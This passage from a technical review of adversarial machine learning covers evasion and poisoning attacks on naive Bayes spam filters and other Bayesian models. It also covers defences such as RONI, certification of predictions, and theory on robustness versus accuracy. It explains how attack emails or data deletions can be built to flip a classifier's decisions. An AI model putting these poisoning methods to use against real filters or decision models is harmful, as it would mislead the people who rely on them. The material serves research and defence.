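Spambase, a public collection from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), contains 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words. Gallego Alcalá used it to measure what an attack does to classifiers with no defence:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 |
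| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 |

Naive Bayes was the least accurate of the four classifiers before the attack, but its accuracy fell the least. Under attack, its lead over the neural network is well within the variation between runs, but its lead over logistic regression is not. The lead over logistic regression agrees with Lowd and Meek's finding that logistic regression was easier to fool with well-chosen words than naive Bayes was.

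Naveiro and colleagues tested their defence on the same collection. When spammers could add one word, plain naive Bayes was 76.1% accurate and missed half of the spam. With the defence, accuracy was 91.9%, and the filter missed 17.7% of the spam and wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. (They list a false-positive rate of 68% for plain naive Bayes, which is incompatible with its accuracy. A rate of 6.8% would fit.) With two added words, the gains were as large or larger:

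| Collection | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, defended | Spam missed, plain | Spam missed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

All these defended filters are built on naive Bayes. On the UCI data, the defended filter was more accurate under attack than plain naive Bayes was when there was no attack. Naveiro and colleagues compare the effect to regularization, which improves a model by keeping it from fitting its training data too closely. They also give the more specific reason seen in the "free" example, that spammers rarely send undisguised spam, so the filter can deliver more of the legitimate mail that resembles it. That advantage depends on spammers attacking, and the comparison doesn't include the defended filter's accuracy on undisguised spam.

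In the main test, the spammer's costs and gains matched the averages that the defender had assumed, which favored the defender. Naveiro and colleagues then made the spammer's beliefs about the filter differ from what the defender assumed. They compared their method, which allows for uncertainty about those beliefs, with a game-theoretic filter that treats them as known. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, the two did about equally well, and a defender who assumed too much uncertainty did worse. When the spammer's beliefs differed more, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy, while the accuracy of Naveiro and colleagues' method stayed above 87% throughout. They didn't test a defender who was badly wrong about the spammer's costs.

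The method is also slow. If spammers can add or remove any words, the number of possible originals doubles with each word in the vocabulary, and the filter has to run a simulation for each one. Checking a random half of the originals, and stopping early when the answer was clear, halved the time for a typical message and reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%. Checking a tenth reduced accuracy to 84.1%.

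### Beyond naive Bayes

The formula above requires a model of how common each message is in each class. Naive Bayes provides one, but logistic regression and most neural networks estimate only the probability of the class given the message. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) therefore work backwards from the input that arrived to the originals that could have produced it. They draw inputs from a model of clean data, simulate an attack on each, and keep those whose attacked version closely resembles the received input. The classifier then averages its predictions over these plausible originals.

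The test used multinomial regression, a version of logistic regression for more than two classes, to classify software as harmless or as one of three kinds of malware. An attacker who could change one of 76 features cut accuracy from 68% to 52%, and the defence restored it to 66%. A simpler defence averaged over every input one change away, treating each as an equally likely original, but did not model what the attacker wanted. With that defence, accuracy stayed at 52%.

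For large neural networks, this search takes too long to run on every input. Gallego and colleagues instead simulate varied attackers during training, so the trained network can classify inputs directly. Gallego Alcalá used a related method on the UCI spam data with logistic regression and a neural network. Both models were more accurate under attack than their undefended versions were on clean mail. Neither work applies these newer defences to naive Bayes.

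More recent research in this line concerns Bayesian predictive models, which are different from naive Bayes despite the name. A Bayesian predictive model keeps a probability distribution over its own parameters and averages its predictions over that distribution, whereas the filters in this section use a single estimate for each probability. The averaging provides a measure of the model's uncertainty, which attackers can target in addition to its predictions.

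Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attack both a model's predictions and its stated uncertainty. They trained a Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits, and it was less certain, as it should be, about pictures of letters, which it had never seen. Small changes to the pixels almost removed this difference, so a user could no longer rely on the network's uncertainty to reject unfamiliar images. In a test on wine quality, attackers who had the network's training data but didn't know its architecture did nearly as well as those who knew everything. The paper's main experiments use linear regression and neural networks.

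The same three researchers propose defences in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025). They represent the attacker as a random process that turns a clean input $x$ into $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x)$, which may also depend on the model under attack. One defence works when an input arrives, and it revives Dalvi and colleagues' question about where the input came from. In its simplest form, it treats the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as the possible originals:

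$$P(y \mid x') \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,P(y \mid x_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x' \mid x_i)}{\sum_k P(x' \mid x_k)}$$

The method gives the most weight to the examples that an attacker would most probably have turned into $x'$, and its full version also averages over the model's parameters. For a given input, this attacker's behaviour doesn't depend on the true class, unlike that of Dalvi and colleagues' spammers, who leave legitimate mail alone.

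Their other defence works during training. For each clean example, it averages the probability of the correct label over many simulated attacks. If the attacker always makes the most damaging change and the model has only one set of parameters, this becomes adversarial training, a standard defence for neural networks that trains the model on attacked examples.

Neither defence requires independent features, but the first is hard to use because it must keep all the training data available, and for many attacks nobody can calculate $P(x' \mid x)$ directly.

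## How can poisoned training data change its predictions, and can that be ruled out?

A filter that retrains on incoming mail to keep up with spammers learns partly from messages those spammers wrote. In the 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to attack SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

The attacker in Nelson and colleagues' study wants the spam filter to block legitimate mail. If it blocks enough, the victim turns it off and sees all the spam. The attacker may also want to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers. The attack works even though the victim correctly labels every attack email as spam. Newsome, Karp and Song suggested a similar attack on virus-detection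 software in 2006 but, according to Nelson and colleagues, didn't test it on a real system.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is a close relative of naive Bayes. If a word occurs in a share $s$ of the spam and a share $h$ of the legitimate mail in the training set, its raw score is

$$\frac{s}{s + h}$$

This score is the probability that a message is spam given only that it contains the word, if both classes are equally common. It carries the same information as a naive Bayes weight. In the four-word filter, "free" has an estimated probability of 0.60 in spam and 0.20 in non-spam, so its score would be 0.75. That equals odds of 3 to 1, and the log of those odds, $\log 3 = 1.10$, is the word's weight. SpamBayes then smooths the score by pulling it towards a default value, more strongly for words that few training messages contain.

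SpamBayes differs from naive Bayes in how it combines the words. Naive Bayes adds up their log-odds, while SpamBayes uses Fisher's method, which was developed to combine independent significance tests. SpamBayes multiplies the scores of the $n$ words and calculates the probability $H$ that $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product. It does the same with one minus each score to get $S$. The message's score is $(1 + H - S)/2$. Two words with scores of 0.9 give a message score of 0.96, where naive Bayes would give a spam probability of 0.99.

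By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. It calculates this score from at most 150 words in the message, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. Words that are absent from the message don't count.

### Why the best attack contains every word

When a victim adds an attacker's email to the spam training set, each word in the email becomes more common in spam, so that word's score rises. The scores of other words fall slightly, because there is now one more spam message without them. This fall is the same whatever else the email contains, so adding a word to the email changes only that word's score.

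Nelson and colleagues combined this with a second observation, that a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. The attacker therefore does best to include every word the victim's legitimate mail might contain. An attacker who knows nothing about that mail sends a whole dictionary, while one who knows the exact text of a future message needs only the words in it. Neither attack requires a search, whereas the poisoning attacks on logistic regression described earlier require two-level optimization.

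The second observation has a small exception, because SpamBayes ignores words with scores near 0.5. A message whose only counted word scores 0.99 also scores 0.99. If the score of another word in the message rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the filter starts to count that word, and the message's score falls to 0.94. This exception matters little for an attack that changes many scores by a large amount.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to the standard versions of naive Bayes. In the multinomial version, a word's probability is its share of all the words in spam, so each extra word in the attack lowers the shares of the others. In the Bernoulli version, absent words also affect the score, so a dictionary attack could backfire. Suppose a Bernoulli filter tracks 90,000 words and has 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker adds 101 messages that each contain all 90,000 words. Each word missing from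 a later message now lowers that message's spam score by 0.02, because a smaller share of spam lacks the word. An ordinary email lacks nearly all of the words, so its score falls by about 1,800. Each word it does contain raises the score by at most 4.6, so it would need at least about 390 different words to offset the drop. Against such a filter, an attacker would do better to include only words that are fairly common in legitimate mail.

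### 101 emails among 10,000

Nelson and colleagues tested three versions of the dictionary attack on a public collection of real email, using training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The first simulated the ideal attack by including every word. The second used an English dictionary with 98,568 words, and the third used the 90,000 most frequent words in USENET messages.

With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training set, the USENET version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. All three versions reduced accuracy so much that the researchers thought most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. The USENET list was shorter than the dictionary but did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

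A small number of emails can do this because many useful signs of legitimate mail are rare words. Suppose a word occurs in 5 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam. Its raw score is 0, the strongest possible evidence that a message is legitimate. After the attack, the word occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2%, compared with 0.1% of legitimate mail. Its score rises to 0.95. The score of a common word barely changes. For example, a word that occurs in 40% of legitimate mail and 5% of spam goes from 0.11 to 0.15.

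The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues point out, because each attack email is very long. At 204 emails, the USENET attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the 10,000 original messages combined. At 101 emails, the ratio would be about 3 to 1, so the attacker would have written roughly three quarters of the words in the training set.

In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each email. With a limit of 1,000, an attacker would need 90 emails to include each of the 90,000 words once, and about 9,000 emails to match the effect of the original 101. Mason also said he hadn't seen spammers use this kind of attack in the four years since a similar paper appeared.

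### Blocking one message

A limit on words would do little against the focused attack, which needs only the words of the message the attacker wants to block. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and used training sets of 5,000 messages. Their simulated attacker had a fixed probability of guessing each word in the target, and it put the words it guessed into every attack email.

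With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attack works despite wrong or missing guesses because the scores of guessed words rise a lot while the others fall only slightly. In the four-word filter, for example, adding 20 spam messages that contain "meeting" but not "thanks" raises the raw score of "meeting" from 0.09 to 0.34 and lowers that of "thanks" from 0.16 to 0.13.

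### Two defences without guarantees

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then compares them on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the email if training on it makes the filter too much worse on average.

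RONI caught every dictionary attack email in the test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. The small training sets help RONI detect these attacks, since one email among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000. But RONI couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because a focused attack targets a future message, and the 50 test messages may contain nothing like it.

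The second defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both score too high for the old thresholds. The defence trains a filter on half of the messages and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. In a preliminary test, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. However, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set, it also labelled almost all the spam as unsure, so a user would have to sort the spam by hand.

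### Proving that a prediction cannot change

Both defences deal with particular attacks. Bian and colleagues instead prove that a naive Bayes prediction will stay the same whatever values certain training entries take. Their starting point is data cleaning. Suppose an insurance company wants to predict which customers will leave, and one customer's record doesn't say whether they live in the United States. Filling the gap with "yes" or "no" gives two possible training sets. If both lead to the same prediction for a new customer, the company doesn't need to find the missing value.

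Ramoni and Sebastiani (2001), in *Robust Learning with Missing Data*, had already used the idea that incomplete data limit the possible estimates, and applied it to naive Bayes. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020) studies classifiers that compare an input with similar stored examples. It calls a prediction a "certain prediction" if it is the same for every possible training set. It also notes that the possible values of an entry can represent repairs to an entry that may be wrong. An entry that an attacker might have altered can therefore be treated as missing.

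With six missing yes-or-no entries there are 64 possible training sets, and with 100 there are about $10^{30}$. For naive Bayes, two scores per label are enough. Suppose label $l$ has $N_l$ training examples, and $E_{l,j}$ of them are known to match the new input on feature $j$. Leaving out a factor that all labels share, the label's score is

$$N_l \prod_{j=1}^{d} \frac{E_{l,j}}{N_l}$$

A label's score is lowest when every missing entry is a mismatch and highest when every missing entry is a match. The highest score is computed by replacing $E_{l,j}$ with $E_{l,j} + M_{l,j}$, where $M_{l,j}$ is the number of missing entries for that label and feature. If one label's lowest score is above the highest score of every other label, the prediction is certified.

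Here is a case with two labels and two features:

| Label | Examples | Feature 1: matches, missing | Feature 2: matches, missing | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6, 2 | 7, 1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| B | 8 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 1.0 | 2.25 |

The lowest score for A is $10 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 4.2$. The highest score for B is $8 \times \tfrac38 \times \tfrac68 = 2.25$. Since 4.2 is greater than 2.25, the classifier predicts A whichever of the 64 possible training sets it is trained on.

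The test is exact, so whenever it fails, some way of filling in the missing entries changes the prediction or produces a tie. Each missing entry belongs to an example with one label, so the entries that lower A's score are separate from those that raise B's. A single training set can therefore combine A's lowest score with B's highest. If A had only 3 and 5 known matches, for example, its lowest score would be 1.5, below B's highest, and the classifier would predict B in that training set.

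This depends on knowing the labels. If labels could also be missing, an example might move from A to B, and the two scores would no longer vary separately. Bian and colleagues use unsmoothed frequencies, but smoothing doesn't affect the reasoning behind the test. With $l = 1$, A's lowest score becomes 3.89 and B's highest becomes 2.24, so the prediction is still certified.

With $n$ examples and $d$ features, counting the matches and missing entries takes time proportional to $nd$, about as long as training the classifier. When there are many new inputs, a program can count each feature value once and reuse the counts.

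### The fewest entries an attacker must alter

The test above assumes that the defender knows which entries might be wrong. If any entry might be wrong, the defender can instead ask how many an attacker would have to alter to change the prediction. Suppose the training data are complete, with 6 and 7 matches for A and 2 and 4 for B. A scores 4.2 and B scores 1.0, and the attacker wants B to win.

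The attacker can turn matches into mismatches among A's examples or mismatches into matches among B's. In either case, the best feature to change is the one with the fewest matches, because each change is then the largest in proportion. The table shows the effect of using only one of these methods:

| Entries altered | A's score, if all the changes are to A | B's score, if all the changes are to B |
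|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.5 |

It takes five alterations to bring A's score below 1.0 by changing only A's examples, and six to raise B's score above 4.2 by changing only B's. Bian and colleagues prove that no mixture of the two methods needs fewer than five, so five is the minimum.

This is because each change to A lowers its score by the same amount, 0.7 here, while each change to B raises its score by at least as much as the one before. If the last change to B in a mixture gained less than 0.7, so did all the earlier ones, and the attacker could replace them all with changes to A. If it gained at least 0.7, further changes to B would gain at least as much, and the attacker could use them to replace the changes to A. So the attacker only has to calculate both columns and choose the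 quicker method. With more than two labels, the attacker repeats this for each alternative label.

The proof relies on raw frequencies, but with smoothing, A's score never reaches zero. Once one feature has no matches left in A, the attacker has to move to another, where each change may achieve less. Changing examples in both classes can then take fewer alterations than changing only one class. Suppose the filter uses two features and Laplace smoothing. A has 10 examples, with 1 match on the first feature and 10 on the second, and B has 8 examples with no matches on either. Changing only A takes 11 alterations and changing only B takes 7, but one change to A and five to B are enough. The attacker can still find the best combination quickly by calculating the effect of each number of changes to A and to B separately.

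### Guarantees against added messages

SpamBayes's attacker adds new examples and leaves existing ones alone, so the count of altered entries doesn't directly apply. But the same kind of calculation gives a guarantee for naive Bayes. For a given input, the most damaging example an attacker can add under label B is a copy of that input, since it matches on every feature. After $k$ copies, B's score in the example is

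$$\frac{(2+k)(4+k)}{8+k}$$

This is 4.0 for four copies and 4.85 for five. The prediction of A, with a score of 4.2, is therefore certified against any four examples added under label B. This calculation is the counterpart of the focused attack for Bernoulli naive Bayes. The defender can use it to find how many messages an attacker needs to flip one prediction in the worst case, but must know the input and repeat the calculation for each one. It doesn't measure how many added messages would ruin the filter as a whole.

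### Several predictions at once

An attacker who wants to put several predictions in doubt can attack each one separately and combine the changes. This may alter more entries than necessary, because one entry can affect several inputs. In an example by Bian and colleagues, six inputs share five feature values. Altering a single entry flips three of the predictions, and three alterations are enough for all six.

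Finding the fewest alterations is NP-complete for data with three or more features. The proof uses the same problem of towns and roads as Gupta and colleagues' hardness result for linear classifiers. Each town becomes a feature value, and each road becomes an input that contains the values of its two towns. Each town's value occurs once among the training examples with the predicted label. Altering that entry reduces the count to zero, which makes the label's score zero for every input with that value. The inputs' other values are so common under that label that altering them has almost no effect. To flip every prediction, the attacker must therefore alter the entry for at least one town on each road, so the fewest alterations give the smallest set of towns that includes an end of every road.

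The proof needs three features because the two towns on a road have to be values of different features. With only two features, the towns would have to split into two groups with no road inside either group. The town problem has a fast solution on such maps, so the proof doesn't work for two features. The proof also depends on a zero count making the score zero, so it doesn't directly cover a classifier with smoothing.

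### Tests on ten data sets

Bian and colleagues tested their methods on ten public data sets covering subjects such as heart disease, wine quality and company bankruptcy. The data sets had between 918 and 568,630 examples and between 8 and 96 features. The researchers sorted measurements into five bins and then removed between 20% and 80% of the entries at random.

With 16 inputs to check, storing the counts made the exact test 10 to 20 times faster than repeating it for each input. The stored-count version was also much faster than sampling 100 possible training sets and checking whether they all led to the same prediction. Sampling can wrongly certify a prediction because it may miss a training set that changes it. The amount of missing data barely affected the exact test's running time.

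They report how fast the test was but not how many predictions passed it. At the higher rates of missing data, few probably did. If 60% of every feature's entries are missing and classes A and B are equally common, at most 40% of A's examples can be known to match on any feature, while at least 60% of B's might match. B's highest score is then always above A's lowest, and vice versa, so the test can't certify either class. At 20% missing, A can pass if its known matches are common enough. If the features all behave alike, the share of matches in the full data has to be more than 25 percentage points higher for A than for B.

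When attacking a single input, the greedy attack is guaranteed to alter the fewest entries possible. It altered fewer than two attacks that used randomness, and it was usually faster. It also did better on most data sets when attacking several inputs, although it is not guaranteed to find the minimum in that case. The share of entries it had to alter was often low and varied between data sets. Predictions about fitness-club members, for example, were easier to change than those about wine.

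### Exact guarantees for other models

The naive Bayes test is sound, meaning it never certifies a prediction that an attacker could change, and complete, meaning it certifies every prediction that no attacker could change. Researchers who want guarantees against poisoning for other models usually have to accept a slower method or a weaker result.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a certification method for models that learn through repeated small adjustments, as neural networks do. Its certificates are sound because it calculates limits on what poisoning can do, but they may be incomplete because those limits may be too wide. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers sound and complete certificates for standard training methods under a broad class of attacks. It uses mixed-integer programming, which is optimization in which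 some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Poisoning Bayesian inference

Recent work on poisoning other Bayesian models doesn't add a theorem or an experiment about naive Bayes. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study attacks on a Bayesian model's distribution over its parameters, called the posterior once it takes the data into account. Their attacker knows the data and the model, and can delete or copy training examples. Each example $X_i$ gets a whole-number weight $w_i$, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if it stays as it was and 2 if it appears twice. The posterior becomes

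$$\pi_w(\theta \mid X) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_i \pi(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi(\theta)$ for the model's beliefs before it sees any data.

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes an earlier version of the attack, in which the attacker chooses an entire posterior to aim for. In the new method, the attacker needs to choose only the quantity they care about, such as the average of one parameter, or a decision that someone will base on the model. A small increase in $w_i$ changes the average of a quantity $h(\theta)$ at a rate equal to the covariance between $h(\theta)$ and $\log \pi(X_i \mid \theta)$. The attacker can estimate this covariance from random samples of the posterior and use it to find which examples to delete. The method treats the weights as continuous, adjusts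 them in small steps, and then rounds them to whole numbers.

One test used radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator had to decide whether to pay 2,000 to reduce radon in a new home, and the model estimated the expected health cost of doing nothing at 2,188. Deleting seven homes from the data, all outside the new home's county, lowered that estimate to 1,976 and reversed the decision. These deletions could affect the estimate because the model shares information between counties.

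Another test used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. Deleting 20 of them reduced the estimated effect of frequent flooding on zinc levels from 0.42 to 0.05, and the range of plausible values then included zero. A simpler attack, which ranked the samples once by their influence and altered the data accordingly, didn't reach its target of zero even with 40 deletions. In a separate simulation, Naveiro and colleagues found that such a ranking goes out of date as the attack changes the posterior.

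The method applies to any Bayesian model whose posterior can be sampled, which would include naive Bayes with a prior distribution over its probabilities. But an attacker on naive Bayes wouldn't need samples to work out the effect of deleting an example, because a deletion only subtracts from the counts. Choosing the best deletions is harder than altering separate entries. Each deletion removes all of an example's feature values at once, so the result depends on which values occur together. Bian and colleagues' greedy proof doesn't cover this case. The 2026 method could search for a damaging set of deletions, but its guarantees don't rule out a smaller set that does the same damage, so a failed search wouldn't certify the prediction.

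## What follows if the data really do have independent features?

The spam filters discussed so far assume that features are independent within each class. Real mail violates this assumption, which might explain why the attacks succeed. Theorists can rule out this explanation by studying data that satisfy the assumption. On such data, naive Bayes with the true probabilities makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs. If an attacker can still fool it, the weakness has another cause.

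Most of this work concerns features that are measurements, such as the brightness of a pixel. The attacker may shift every feature, each by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, whereas a spammer changes a few words completely. A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right without an attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the most damaging shift allowed.

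### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which these two goals conflict. The class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. Given the class, all the features are independent, so the correct score is the naive Bayes score:

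$$x_1 \log\frac{p}{1-p} + 2\eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

With $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature indicates the right class only 51.2% of the time, but the average of 10,000 such features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong class, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. With $p = 0.95$, the strong feature adds or subtracts 2.94 in the naive Bayes score, while the weak features together contribute 18 on average in favour of the true class.

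Now an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This is tiny compared with the feature's own standard deviation of 1, but it moves the mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The weak features now look exactly as they would if the input belonged to the other class, and their average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. Smaller shifts do less damage:

| Shift of each weak feature | Accuracy of naive Bayes | Accuracy of the strong feature alone |
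|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99.1% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 92.0% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 66.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.6% | 95% |

The strong feature is safe because a shift of 0.06 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$ (assuming that the classifier uses only its sign).

The weak features are so useful together because they are independent. If they were 10,000 copies of one measurement, their average would still be right only 51.2% of the time. With independent features, the noise mostly cancels in the sum while the small signals add up, and so do the attacker's small shifts.

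### Why no other classifier does better

Perhaps a cleverer classifier could use the weak features without being so exposed. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its robust accuracy against shifts of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 19% accuracy on attacked ones, and one with 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 76%.

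The proof depends on how often the strong feature and the weak ones indicate different classes. In ordinary data, this happens only when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time, so a highly accurate classifier must follow the weak features in these cases. After the attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong class, so they conflict with the strong feature exactly when it is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations because the conflicting inputs look the same in both.

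Let $q$ be the share of conflicts in which the classifier sides with the strong feature, and $r$ the share of agreements in which it goes against both. Then

$$\text{ordinary error} = (1-p)\,q + p\,r \qquad\qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le p\,q + (1-p)\,r$$

Multiplying the ordinary error by $p/(1-p)$ gives at least $pq + (1-p)r$, which proves the theorem. A classifier whose prediction always matches the strong feature has $q = 1$ and $r = 0$. It is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so the bound can't be improved at an ordinary error of 5%.

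This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier is trained, so more data wouldn't help. It requires the weak features to be independent of the strong feature given the class, but not of one another. Their independence from one another matters because it makes 99.95% accuracy possible.

Adversarial training finds the safer rule, as Tsipras and colleagues proved for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to keep training examples far from the threshold. With $\eta$ of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ of at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero. For each unit of weight, a weak feature adds $\eta$ to the correct side on average but lets the attacker take away $2\eta$, so using it hurts the classifier under attack. The textbook-style *From Approximation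 to Emergence* (2026) uses a similar example and points out that such features may be the reason for excellent ordinary accuracy, even though a robust classifier needs features that still predict the class after the attacker's changes.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network was 92.2% accurate, but an attacker who could change each pixel value by 8/255 of its range reduced this to zero. An adversarially trained network was 79.6% accurate on clean photographs and 41.9% accurate under attack. In a simpler test, a linear classifier learned to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the digit, some of which may have looked informative only by chance. Adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation with the digit was below a certain level. With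 small training sets, however, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially handwritten digits.

These experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs. In the constructed data, no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, whereas people seem to recognize photographs accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They also argue that models might rely on such features even when a perfect classifier exists. That would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy today, but the conflict would then be a property of current models rather than of the data.

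### Robustness can take more examples

On other data with independent features, naive Bayes can be accurate and robust, but it needs more training examples to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this with two models of data.

In their Gaussian model, an input of class $y$ is $y\theta$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features. The learner doesn't know the vector $\theta$, whose length is about $\sqrt{d}$. From $n$ labelled examples, it computes the weights

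$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

and predicts the sign of $\hat w \cdot x$. Up to a constant factor, this is Gaussian naive Bayes for equally common classes with opposite means and one shared standard deviation.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 5$. An attacker can shift each feature by 0.5, a tenth of the noise. The formulas for normal distributions then give approximately:

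| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

After one example, each weight is $+1$ or $-1$ plus noise of size 5, so the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because the errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel out. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift every feature against the sign of its weight, and then the errors no longer cancel. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so shifts of 0.5 lower the score of a positive input by about 20,300, roughly twice the average positive input's score of 10,000. With the true weights, the same attack would lower the score by 5,000.

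Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With the formula above, 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ when $\varepsilon$ is between about $d^{-1/4}$ and $1/4$. They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any method has an average robust error of nearly one half, about the same as always predicting one class.

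For this lower bound, $\theta$ itself is random. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of the average input is some vector $\bar z$ for the positive class and $-\bar z$ for the negative class. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Given the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. The attacker can do this only if no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. The attack is possible with few examples, because the estimate stays close to zero, but with more examples some entries become too large.

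The attacker needs only the training examples to calculate this shift, and uses the same shift against every classifier trained on them, so this is also a simple case of attack transfer.

### When rounding is enough

In the other model in Schmidt and colleagues' paper, the Bernoulli model, each feature is $+1$ or $-1$. The two classes have opposite fixed patterns, and each feature independently matches the pattern for the example's class with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$. When $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for 99% ordinary accuracy.

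Linear classifiers are still vulnerable to small shifts. A feature matches the pattern only slightly more often than not, so on average it contributes $2\tau$ to the correct side. If $\tau = 0.1$, shifting each feature by more than 0.2 outweighs this contribution. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear classifier has a small robust error for shifts above $3\tau$, and that for shifts comparable to $\tau$, learning a robust linear classifier takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$ examples.

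A classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ avoids the problem. Since the original value was one of these two, rounding undoes every shift smaller than 1, and a single training example is enough for robust accuracy of 99%. In the Gaussian model, an unaltered feature can have any value, so the classifier cannot separate the attacker's shift from the original value. The lower bound for that model also covers nonlinear classifiers, so no form of rounding can avoid it.

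Rounding helps only against attackers who make partial changes. A spammer who adds a word changes that word's feature from absent to present, and rounding does not alter the new value.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar difference between real image collections. The handwritten digits in MNIST are almost black and white, and adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to become robust. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack but was only 47% accurate on new images under attack. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

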